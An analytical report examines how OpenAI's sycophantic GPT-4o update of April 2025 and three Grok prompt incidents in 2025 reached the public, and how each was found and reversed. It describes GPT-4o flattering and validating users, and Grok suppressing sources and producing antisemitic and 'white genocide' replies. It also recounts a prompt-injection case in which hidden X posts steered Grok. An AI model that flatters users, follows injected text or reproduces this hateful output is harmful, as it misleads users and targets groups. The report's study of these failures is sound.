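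OpenAI said it had no specific deployment evaluations that tracked sycophancy. It had research projects on related problems, including emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user back to himself, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that work on sycophancy tests was under way. This explains why no test was ready in April, but not why OpenAI kept releasing updates to the model's personality before it had one.

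Adler also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. A test that challenges correct answers to factual questions might have found little, because work by Shapira and colleagues suggests that an approval signal changes personal advice far more than answers about settled facts. Williams and colleagues found that standard sycophancy tests often missed the manipulative behaviour in the models they trained.

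The April model's flattery was much less subtle. Testing the model on a few dozen bad business plans and worrying personal messages would probably have exposed it, if someone had graded the replies against a fixed standard. Comparing the model only with the March version would have understated the problem, since Altman thought more than one recent update had been too sycophantic.

Setting that standard is difficult because praise is sometimes deserved. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, the head of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, said in a Reddit Q&A just after the rollback that OpenAI was developing new measures of sycophancy. She also said that future models would have to distinguish affirming support from uncritical agreement.

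A good test can also lose its value if the developer trains on it. Adler warned Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid flattery that people will notice. If OpenAI rewarded a model for passing its sycophancy test and then used the same test to approve the launch, it would repeat the mistake it made with thumbs clicks.

Mowshowitz objected more broadly that OpenAI tests for particular problems it has thought of, so a new sycophancy test will not catch the next unexpected fault. He wanted staff to imagine what else might soon go wrong, and to write tests for those failures as well as for everything in the Model Spec. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that its evaluations would not catch everything. The reason to have people try the model by hand is to find faults that nobody has written a test for.

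### The decision to release HH

According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company considered whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users who had tried the model responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

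Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called the winning candidate HH. According to four employees, it had won on users' preferences and daily return visits. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH, and a member of the team said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

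Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By then the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company. Neither account names the person who made the final decision.

In both accounts, staff had doubts and favourable user data outweighed them. OpenAI says its testers felt a vague unease, mostly about style, whereas the employees in the Times describe a team that was already discussing sycophancy by name. Both versions can be literally true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding of the hands-on tests. In that case, the review had no dependable way to get a specific worry from the people who noticed it to the people who made the decision. But if those who approved the launch had read the Slack discussion, OpenAI's post understates the warning they received.

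Retellings have made the warning sound stronger than it was in the original reporting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that the Model Behavior team "warned against the release". The Times article it summarises reports the team's criticism of HH but does not say that the team advised against launching it. OpenAI's internal records could show whether it did, and some may become public. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

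OpenAI had also received a warning from outside the company in March, when Altman and other leaders got emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails concerned earlier versions, but they were a reason to take complaints about excessive validation seriously. Neither account says that anyone considered the emails when reviewing HH.

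It is easy to give the testers' unease too much weight in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, and reviewers learn little from a warning that accompanies every release. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 updates are seriously sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 9 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Then 9 of the 36 updates that make them uneasy, or 25%, are seriously sycophantic. That is too low to justify scrapping every such update, but high enough to justify finding out what is bothering the testers.

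A good A/B result should not have reduced that suspicion. Suppose trial users favour 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of sound ones. Of the 36 updates that made the testers uneasy, about 8 sycophantic and 16 sound ones would do well in the A/B test, so a good result raises the chance that such an update is sycophantic from 25% to 33%. Users' approval is good evidence against many faults, such as confusing answers, but if users tend to like flattery, it is also slight evidence of sycophancy.

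Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had tried the model. Mowshowitz would give those people a veto. If they collectively felt something was wrong, the company would have to find out why and convince them before it could launch.

The main argument against giving testers a veto is that tastes differ, so testers might block a harmless change of style. Jang said that some users enjoyed the April model's outgoing, emoji-filled personality while others found it cringeworthy. Mowshowitz's version of the veto reduces this risk because the company can still try to persuade the testers.

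OpenAI could also have delayed the release by a few days to investigate the complaint, a less drastic step than the choice it described between launching the update and withholding it. For example, it could have put the same hundred personal questions to HH and to older versions, and asked people who had not written the questions to grade the answers. OpenAI mentioned no deadline that would have prevented a delay.

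### What OpenAI promised

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. The company would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests, check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, and give more weight to spot checks. In some cases it would let volunteers try an update in an "alpha" phase before launch. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and it would give more attention in its safety work to the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

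OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is its most direct response to the HH decision. Under that rule, OpenAI could no longer dismiss the testers' doubts just because they were subjective. Mowshowitz welcomed it as a form of the veto he wanted, though he was stunned that such doubts could not block a launch before. But OpenAI did not say who could stop a launch or how strong the evidence would have to be. A manager could formally consider the testers' objections, release the model anyway, and still claim to have followed the new process.

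OpenAI also did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quoted, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. On 29 April OpenAI had said it would change how it uses feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but it would do less for someone whom ChatGPT has convinced that he is a genius, because he may stay satisfied for months.

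## How did changes to its instructions make Grok misbehave in February, May and July 2025?

xAI blamed all three Grok faults on the instructions that the model received, rather than on a training run like the one behind GPT-4o's flattery. Its controls also failed differently from OpenAI's. OpenAI tested its April update and misjudged the results, whereas the February and May changes to Grok reached the public without passing any review. In July the cause, according to xAI, was a software update that brought back old instructions by accident.

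### February: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February 2025. Within days, X users asked it who spread the most misinformation and looked at the reasoning it displayed. There they found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

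The instruction limited the evidence Grok could use without telling it what to conclude. Suppose Grok retrieved ten articles about misinformation and six of them named Musk. It would discard those six and could then summarise the other four accurately. Every sentence in the answer might be true and every source real, so a reader would have little reason to suspect anything was missing.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit on X. He said an employee who thought the change would help had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved.

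xAI failed to ensure that a second person approved the change. Babuschkin's explanation doesn't make clear whether xAI had no rule requiring this or had one that its software did not enforce. Either way, one employee could change what Grok told everyone. Blaming the employee's grasp of company culture overlooks that reviews exist partly to catch mistakes by well-meaning new staff. This employee may have been trying to fix a known problem. The week before, xAI had patched Grok for telling users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty.

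Babuschkin thought that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt and removed the instruction once they complained. That openness helped, but only after the instruction had reached the public, and only because users asked a question that exposed it. An edit about a less famous person might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

When Nolan put the question to Grok again for Fortune, it replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation", so the restriction had evidently been removed. By April, however, the answers had softened again. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in which Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other means, such as further training, but different search results could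 also explain the change. When someone asked xAI to be open about any controls other than the prompt as well, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

### May: an edit that bypassed code review

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For the next few hours the bot kept bringing up "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white farmers in South Africa are victims of an organised campaign of killing. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then started discussing attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Another user asked about a pitcher's pay and got a reply that did not mention baseball. When people complained, Grok apologised and then often returned to the subject of South Africa.

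xAI said the edit had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had violated its internal policies and core values. It did not publish the text. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa should have left baseball alone, so either the edit lacked such a condition or the model ignored it.

Grok's replies to several users included the claim that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real and to regard the song "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. It also produced a purported temporary system prompt, which reportedly included an instruction to doubt "mainstream narratives". A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, because it can make up a plausible prompt as easily as any other text. But users had also found the February instruction in Grok's output, and Babuschkin had confirmed that instruction.

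The reported wording of the edit might also explain Grok's replies about the Holocaust. On 15 May Grok told a user that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder suggested that Grok had applied a general instruction to distrust established accounts to a subject the instruction's author never had in mind. However, the off-topic replies had largely stopped the day before, which weakens this explanation. xAI did not clarify whether the edit had caused the Holocaust replies.

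Unlike in February, xAI said it had a code review process in place, which required a colleague to read and approve each change to the prompt before it took effect. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) relays the company's statement that whoever made the May edit circumvented this review. xAI did not explain how the person did so or say who it was. Musk had often promoted the "white genocide" claim himself, which led some critics to suspect that the order came from the company's leadership, but no public evidence identifies the person responsible.

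Because employees could bypass xAI's review of prompt changes, it was a rule for them to follow rather than a launch gate. To make it a gate, xAI would have needed its systems to block any prompt without a recorded approval from a second person. The company promised something close to this when it said it would add measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

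Publishing the prompts gave outsiders a dated record of the instructions, which they previously had to extract from the chatbot. But a published prompt shows only what a developer has written down. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a later paper on regulating such instructions, warns that prompt text is not "a reliable substitute for evidence" about how a system with many layers behaves. It also recommends that regulators look at how prompts change over time. None of xAI's three promises in May included testing how Grok behaved under a new prompt before release or mentioned the software that assembles the prompt.

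### July: deliberate edits and an accidental one

Musk had been unhappy with Grok's politics for weeks before the July fault. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". He then asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Michelle Obama is a man. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

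Two changes to Grok's instructions came within days of each other, and many accounts treat them as one. xAI made one deliberately and published it, but the other, according to xAI, was accidental and did not appear in its published prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of system prompts that traced xAI's changes on GitHub, provides the dates of the two later edits.

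| Date in July 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | Intended? | Published on GitHub? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | Grok should assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and may make "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated | Yes | Yes |
| 7, about 11 PM Pacific time | A code update adds eleven old instructions, including ones on tone and giving offence | No, according to xAI | No |
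| 9 | xAI deletes the permission to be politically incorrect | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | xAI adds a reworded version of that permission | Yes | Yes |

Users noticed the deliberate edits first. On the morning of 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok had moved to the right. Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. The new instructions could be expected to produce this kind of slant, although the accidental change had also taken effect by the time the article appeared.

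A different set of Grok posts drew worldwide attention the same day. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in floods in Texas "future fascists". Asked to identify a person in a screenshot, Grok named Steinberg and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", an antisemitic catchphrase. A user then asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok chose Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic version of Hitler in a video game. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, while other users got it to write violent rape stories.

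### What the old instructions did

In a statement on 12 July, xAI (2025) listed the instructions the code update had added. Several were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and not promising users any action. Others told Grok that it was "maximally based", slang for being unashamed of one's opinions, and not to defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media".

xAI ran ablations to find out which lines had caused the hateful replies. Running one on a prompt takes far less work than retraining a model, because the developer only has to delete a line and give the same model the same posts again. If the hateful replies stop, the line was probably needed to produce them. xAI blamed three of the eleven instructions.

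One line told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI did not describe this line's effect separately, but it presumably made Grok less likely to withhold a reply because it was offensive.

Another instruction was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." xAI explained this one's effect most specifically, saying it made Grok put consistency with earlier posts in a thread ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. The instruction would have been harmless in a friendly thread, but in one full of slurs it led Grok to reply in a hateful tone.

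The remaining line told Grok to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat information already in the post. xAI found that the instructions sometimes led Grok to set aside its core values to engage the user, which could produce "unethical or controversial opinions". The line also discouraged safe but dull answers. If a user asked what a bigoted phrase meant, Grok could avoid repeating the thread more easily by joining in with the bigotry than by plainly explaining the phrase.

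Together, these lines gave strangers on X unusual power over Grok. Neumann and colleagues describe a hierarchy that developers use to decide whose words a model should follow. The system prompt ranks highest, the user's message comes next, and text that the software fetches from elsewhere ranks lowest. This order protects the model by keeping hostile text, such as text on a web page, from overruling the developer. But a system prompt that tells the model to reflect the tone of a post makes it follow the text it should trust least, so to obey the developer it must also copy the tone of a hostile post.

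X posts could steer Grok even before July. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, described in February 2025 how a user had posted hidden instructions on X next to an invented word. When anyone used that word in a question, Grok found the post and followed its instruction to reply with a haiku. The July instructions made this weakness worse, because a post's tone could now influence the answer even if the post contained no command.

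xAI did not publish the results of the ablations, so outsiders cannot tell whether one line was enough to cause the fault or whether it took all three. The bigger gap concerns the deliberate edits of 4 to 6 July. If xAI left them in place throughout and removed only the old instructions, it would have learned that the old instructions were necessary, but not that they were sufficient. To separate the two causes, it would have had to test four versions of the prompt: with neither change, with each one alone, and with both.

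The timing favours xAI's explanation, because the flood of antisemitic posts came only after the old instructions returned, although the permission to be politically incorrect had been in force for a day or more by then. That permission might still have made Grok react more strongly to being told that it was not afraid to offend. xAI deleted the permission on 9 July, which suggests that it considered this possibility. It then added a similar one three days later, on the day it published its explanation.

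### Why the tests missed the code update

xAI said that it had tested Grok thoroughly. Before connecting a new version of the model to the bot on X, it tested the model on its own for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then connected the model to the bot and tested the whole, including the bot's system prompt and tools, against the range of personas found on X. These end-to-end tests, which run a system from the incoming post to the finished reply, were meant to assess truthfulness and behaviour. They also included red teaming.

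The weakness lies in what set the tests off. A simple formula helps to show it. Let S be the written system prompt, P the posts the software retrieves, Q the user's question, and M the model. The prompt assembly code, A, combines the three texts, and the model answers the result:

answer = M(A(S, P, Q))

The 7 July update replaced A with a version that also added the old instructions, D:

answer = M(A(S, P, Q) + D)

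Neither the model nor the prompt had changed, so a company that tests its bot only when it has a new model, and reviews its prompt only when someone edits it, would have had no reason to do either. But the model was now receiving different text from what it had received in the tests. The review that xAI had promised in May would not have helped either, because nobody had submitted a change to the prompt.

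xAI's statement does not settle whether it ran the end-to-end tests on the code update. It begins by saying that the company follows standard procedures "before releasing changes" to the bot, which could include changes to code. The detailed account that follows mentions only new versions of the model. If code updates did not count, xAI simply never tested this one.

If xAI did test it, the tests could still have missed the fault in two ways. The test software might have assembled the prompt differently from the live system on X, leaving out the old instructions. Or the prompt might have included them, but the simulated users were too well-behaved to reveal their effect. For example, if one conversation in 500 takes place in a hateful thread, a random sample of 200 conversations has about a 67% chance (0.998²⁰⁰) of including none. On X, people use Grok so much that such threads would turn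 up constantly.

A much simpler check would have caught the change. xAI could have assembled the prompt for a single post with the old code and again with the new code, then compared the two texts. The comparison would have shown eleven extra instructions. This check only requires someone to explain why the texts differ, so xAI would not have had to guess what might go wrong or simulate neo-Nazi users.

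After the fault, xAI deleted the old instructions, removed the code that had added them and reworked the surrounding system. It simulated the posts and threads that had set off the hateful replies, and said this confirmed that the repair worked. It also said it had added tools for observing the bot and new "pre-release processes", but did not describe them. It promised to publish the bot's new system prompt. Rerunning those threads is a sensible way to check the repair, but it doesn't show how the bot will respond to the next unexpected change in its code.

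### Does xAI's explanation hold?

xAI wrote that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. In one sense this is plausible. The company says that no other service running on a Grok model had the fault, which is what one would expect if the trouble lay in the code of the bot on X. But those services did not all put the model into public threads with people who were trying to provoke it, so their good behaviour is only partial evidence.

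On the day xAI published this explanation, Musk gave a different one. According to Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the pre-trained model on which a developer builds a chatbot. Musk said the next foundation model would be much better.

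Musk had earlier put the blame elsewhere, saying on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that allowed people to manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. A regression is a software update that breaks something that used to work, so this remark fits xAI's statement well. The company's first response, on 8 July, had pointed towards training instead. In that post, xAI said users' reports helped it to "update the model where training could be improved", as quoted in PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025).

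xAI and Musk can both be right if the old instructions triggered the behaviour and a weakness in the model, which a prompt alone could not cure, made it possible. The instructions may explain why Grok praised Hitler on 8 July and not on 6 July, but not why a chatbot told to match the tone of a thread would go as far as recommending death camps. A better-trained model might have matched the informal tone but refused to produce such content.

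Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quoted, took this objection further. He thought it "very credulous" to blame a change of prompt, because a small edit could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If the edit had been enough, he argued, that showed how lax xAI was about model safety. Bicking cited no experiment, and his claim about other models may be too confident. Anyone could test it by giving several chatbots the eleven published instructions and a set of hateful threads. If the others refused and Grok did not, much of the fault would lie in Grok's underlying model.

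The model's weights may also have changed. Musk had asked for politically incorrect training material on 21 June and announced an improved Grok two weeks later. If xAI retrained the model on such material in between, the deliberate edits and the old instructions were applied to a model that already behaved differently. xAI has not said whether any of that material was used to train the version that was answering users on 8 July.

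Critics also pointed to Nazi references that Grok made, according to Engadget, without any prompting. These seem to contradict Musk's claim that users had manipulated it. But Grok replies when someone tags it, so every reply has some kind of prompt. It matters more whether the hatred was already present in the user's question, the thread or the posts that Grok retrieved.

The request for the historical figure best suited to deal with "this problem" plainly invited an offensive answer. But Grok also replied with an antisemitic catchphrase when asked only to identify the person in the screenshot. xAI's explanation can account for that reply if the phrase was already in the thread or in something Grok found on X. People on X do use the phrase, and xAI acknowledged on 15 July that a web search had led the newer Grok 4 to give its surname as "MechaHitler". If the phrase was not in any of the text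 Grok received, it must have come from training, and copying the tone of other posts could not fully explain the reply.

Outsiders can't decide between these possibilities without the complete input for each reply. Screenshots show the question and the answer but not the posts that Grok retrieved. Burke (2025) reported the next day, in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, that xAI had also removed many of the replies. The company presumably has records of at least some of the inputs, since it simulated the threads.

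Willison first guessed that the published edits of 4 to 6 July had caused the fault. After reading xAI's statement, he searched the company's published prompt history for the offending line about political correctness and did not find it. xAI's account could still be true. The company called the instructions deprecated, meaning that it had stopped using them, and it began publishing prompts only in May, so any lines it dropped before then would never have appeared on GitHub. But nobody outside xAI can confirm when it last used the old instructions or why its code still contained them.

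Willison blamed xAI's public record, which employees kept by copying prompts to GitHub by hand. He thought xAI should publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use. This would prevent delays and omissions, but it would have revealed the July fault only if xAI had published the complete instructions, including everything the code added to the written prompt.

Neumann and colleagues mistakenly write that xAI attributed the July fault to "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt. xAI gave that explanation for the May fault, and attributed the July one to an ordinary update with an unexpected effect. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because restricting who may edit the prompt does not stop an approved programmer from changing the code around it.

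Outsiders cannot verify xAI's most important claims because the company has not released the code update, the full inputs or the ablation results. Nor has it shown that the weights were the same before and after 4 July. Its account fits the timing of the posts and explains many of them, but outsiders cannot rule out that the deliberate edits or the training contributed.

### What the deliberate edits did to Grok's politics

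The published prompts made it possible to test xAI's deliberate edits. Stuart Thompson, Teresa Mondría Terol and two colleagues at the New York Times did this for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, published on 2 September 2025. They used Grok's API, which lets other companies' software use the model, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated older versions of the chatbot by supplying system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method.

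One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, which allowed politically incorrect claims, it said data suggested that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". In June, Musk had accused Grok of repeating the media's views on this subject.

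By 11 July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a passage from the Times reporting that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also describes a shift to the left, but The Decoder's summary that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics omits it. At least 21 answers therefore moved right and about 14 moved left, so at most about six stayed the same.

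The Times took the leftward shift as a sign that Musk had little control over the result. The instructions may help explain the shift, because they told Grok to distrust the media and worry less about giving offence, not to be conservative. A model that relies less on news reports has to rely more on what it learned in training, which may lean right on one subject and left on another. The edits could also have opposite effects on the same subject. On 8 July Grok said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but on 11 July, under that day's instructions, it said that there were two and called the other view "subjective fluff".

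Some changes came soon after Musk complained about an answer. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to fix the answer by the next morning. Grok then named low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns, according to WUSF's (2025) summary of a radio interview with Kate Conger, one of the Times reporters. A company can make such a change overnight only by editing the instructions or something else as quick to alter, and xAI published no test of the change before the new answer appeared.

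The strongest evidence that the prompt was responsible comes from a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. The Times called it "Unprompted Grok" and gave it the same questions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. If the underlying model was the same, the difference must have come largely from xAI's instructions.

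The experiment only partly reproduces what the public saw. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so comparing the public chatbot before and after that date would mix the effects of a new model with those of new instructions. Running every prompt on one model allowed the Times to avoid this problem, but the results then show how the prompts affected that model, not exactly what users read at the time. The recreated versions also lacked the threads and trolls of X, and the published prompts did not include the eleven old instructions. The experiment therefore measures the political slant that xAI introduced on purpose, but it cannot establish what caused Grok to praise Hitler.

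Later research shows that API tests can give very different results from the public product and miss changes to it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) examined how readily chatbots endorsed ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, Grok 4's scores on its website averaged 33.2 and ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they averaged 71.0 and ranged from 70 to 75, although xAI had announced no new version. The API average was 24.8 both times.

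No academic team appears to have repeated the Times experiment. The closest study of Grok's prompts is *Don't Change My View* (2025), which tested a method for detecting ideological bias. It compared Grok 4's published prompt with a copy the researchers had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and the results suggested that the method works on long commercial prompts as well as short invented ones. Because the researchers wrote the biased version themselves, the test does not show how biased xAI's own edits were.

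*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok on questions about abortion. Grok 3, tested in February 2026, took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and the first follow-up pressing it for one. Grok 4.3, tested that July, took a position far more often, and adapted its answers to conservative users but no longer to liberal ones. The author notes that this shows a change between releases but not its cause. Grok 3 is no longer available, so researchers can't rerun the Times questions or xAI's July 2025 ablations on the model that was answering users on 8 July that year.

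## How were the faults found and reversed, and were the restored versions sound?

In all four cases, people outside the company publicised the fault before OpenAI or xAI acknowledged it. The table gives the documented dates and, where known, the hour in Pacific time. A blank cell means no time is documented.

| Incident in 2025 | Change live | First public complaint | First mitigation | Full reversal | Who noticed |
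|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February | | 23 February | 23 February: xAI removes the instruction | 23 February, by the same step | X users who saw the instruction |
| GPT-4o, April | 24 to 25 April | About 25 April | Late on 27 April: new system prompt | 28 to 29 April: return to an earlier model | Users, and OpenAI through its monitoring |
| Grok, May | 14 May, about 3:15 AM | 14 May | | By 16 May: earlier prompt restored | X users and a New York Times reporter |
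| Grok, July | 7 July, about 11 PM | 8 July | 8 July, about 3:13 PM: xAI disables the bot | By 12 July: old instructions deleted | X users and xAI staff |

### How long the faults lasted

xAI did not say when the February edit went live, but it was probably shortly before the first complaints. On 22 February The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) described Grok naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation. The next day an X user, Wyatt Walls, posted the instruction that suppressed such answers. xAI removed it the same day, and by 25 February MacRumors (2025) found that Grok was apparently mentioning Musk and Trump again.

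OpenAI took longer to decide that it had a problem. It finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April, then monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. The faulty version was available to everyone for about four days, and OpenAI spent only the last of those days replacing it. OpenAI did not mention setting any limit before the release that would have triggered an automatic withdrawal.

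In May, New York Times investigative reporter Aric Toler first documented the "white genocide" replies, according to The Decoder. xAI gave the time of the prompt edit to within minutes but did not say when it restored the old prompt. Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll on 15 May, and if xAI had already restored the prompt by then, that reply came from the supposedly sound version.

xAI said it noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately. But it disabled the bot only at about 3:13 PM, 16 hours after the update went live. Even if "morning" meant just before noon, the bot kept answering for more than three hours after the company knew about the fault. xAI had promised in May to have a team monitor Grok around the clock, but it did not say in its July statement whether that team raised the alarm.

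Grok's own explanation was wrong. At about 3 PM Pacific time that day, it called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", as Czopek reports, but xAI later said the cause was not in the model. About an hour after Grok's post, the Grok account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like a filter on finished replies, but xAI did not name one among the repairs it listed on 12 July.

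### Why a model takes longer to replace

The software reads the system prompt again for every request, so a developer can undo an edit by putting the old text back, and the next answer follows it. This can take minutes, although xAI did not publish exact times for its reversals.

A model's weights are far larger than its prompt, and servers have to load them into memory before they can answer. A company with a busy service can't switch all its servers at once, because users would get no answers while the older model loaded. Suppose it has 1,000 servers and can spare 50 at a time. If each group needs an hour to load and check the older version, the replacement takes 20 hours. OpenAI has not described its procedure in such detail, but it restored the earlier model in stages. BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed* reports that free users got it before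 paying ones.

Finding the cause can take longer than either kind of reversal. In February the offending instruction was visible, so xAI knew what to delete. In July it had to run experiments to find out which instructions were responsible. Disabling the bot stopped the harm in the meantime, but people who used it for harmless questions lost it too. OpenAI could not do the same without taking ChatGPT's default model away from hundreds of millions of people.

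### Repairing a fault with a prompt edit

OpenAI made its first repair by changing the system prompt, which can be done quickly. In February, one xAI employee had changed Grok's system prompt without approval to alter its answers. That same week, after Grok said that Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI added an instruction to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, and promised a permanent fix once it understood the cause.

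The wording of OpenAI's patch became public because a user had extracted the system prompt before and after the change. Willison (2025) compared the two versions and showed that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction had not caused the fault, which undercuts McLaughlin's first explanation. It called the new wording a temporary workaround during the rollback.

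xAI also deleted a line early on and then blamed other text. It removed Grok's published permission to be politically incorrect on 8 July, according to Michigan Public, or on 9 July, according to the dates on GitHub. Four days after the fault it blamed three instructions that had never appeared in its published prompts. Removing a plausible cause is sensible in an emergency, but an improvement afterwards does not prove that the cause was the right one.

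A reviewer also cannot judge an instruction by its wording alone. OpenAI's line about the user's "vibe" closely resembles the instruction to reflect a post's tone that xAI blamed for Grok's hateful replies. Observers told Willison that OpenAI's line had been in ChatGPT's prompt long before April. The similar instruction was much more dangerous in Grok, which replied in public threads full of slurs.

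A prompt repair would be acceptable if a second person had to approve it, a check xAI did not enforce in February and May. The company should also compare answers under the old and new prompts before release. The test questions should include those that prompted the complaints and ordinary ones on other subjects, because the May edit to Grok also affected conversations about baseball. Tests of OpenAI's patch should have included messages from people in distress, since an instruction against flattery might also make ChatGPT cold towards them.

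The repair should only restore the earlier behaviour, and it should expire on a fixed date unless it passes a full review. Otherwise emergency edits could gradually become the normal way to change the product.

Testing a patch delays the fix, but running a few hundred questions through two prompts takes much less time than retraining a model. OpenAI had already spent two days watching the April update, and it could have prepared and tested a patch in that time. If a fault is too dangerous to leave in place for another hour, the company can deploy the approved patch first and finish the tests the same day.

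OpenAI's patch meets some of these conditions. It addressed the behaviour that users had complained about. Altman had announced on Sunday that fixes were coming, and the company began replacing the model the next day. OpenAI did not say who approved the patch's wording or how the company tested it. Its 2 May post also does not make clear whether the company kept the new instructions after restoring the older model. If it did, users received a model and prompt that had not been in general use together before.

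### Which version did OpenAI restore?

OpenAI said only that it had returned to the "previous GPT-4o version". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, which OpenAI had released in late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, instead names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024.

The evidence favours GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries rely on interviews with OpenAI employees and explain why the company chose that version, while the newsletter cites no source for the November date. Returning to the November version would also have skipped the March update, so OpenAI could hardly have called the result the previous version. The newsletter may have taken the name from the dated versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to software developers, which were not necessarily the ones running in ChatGPT.

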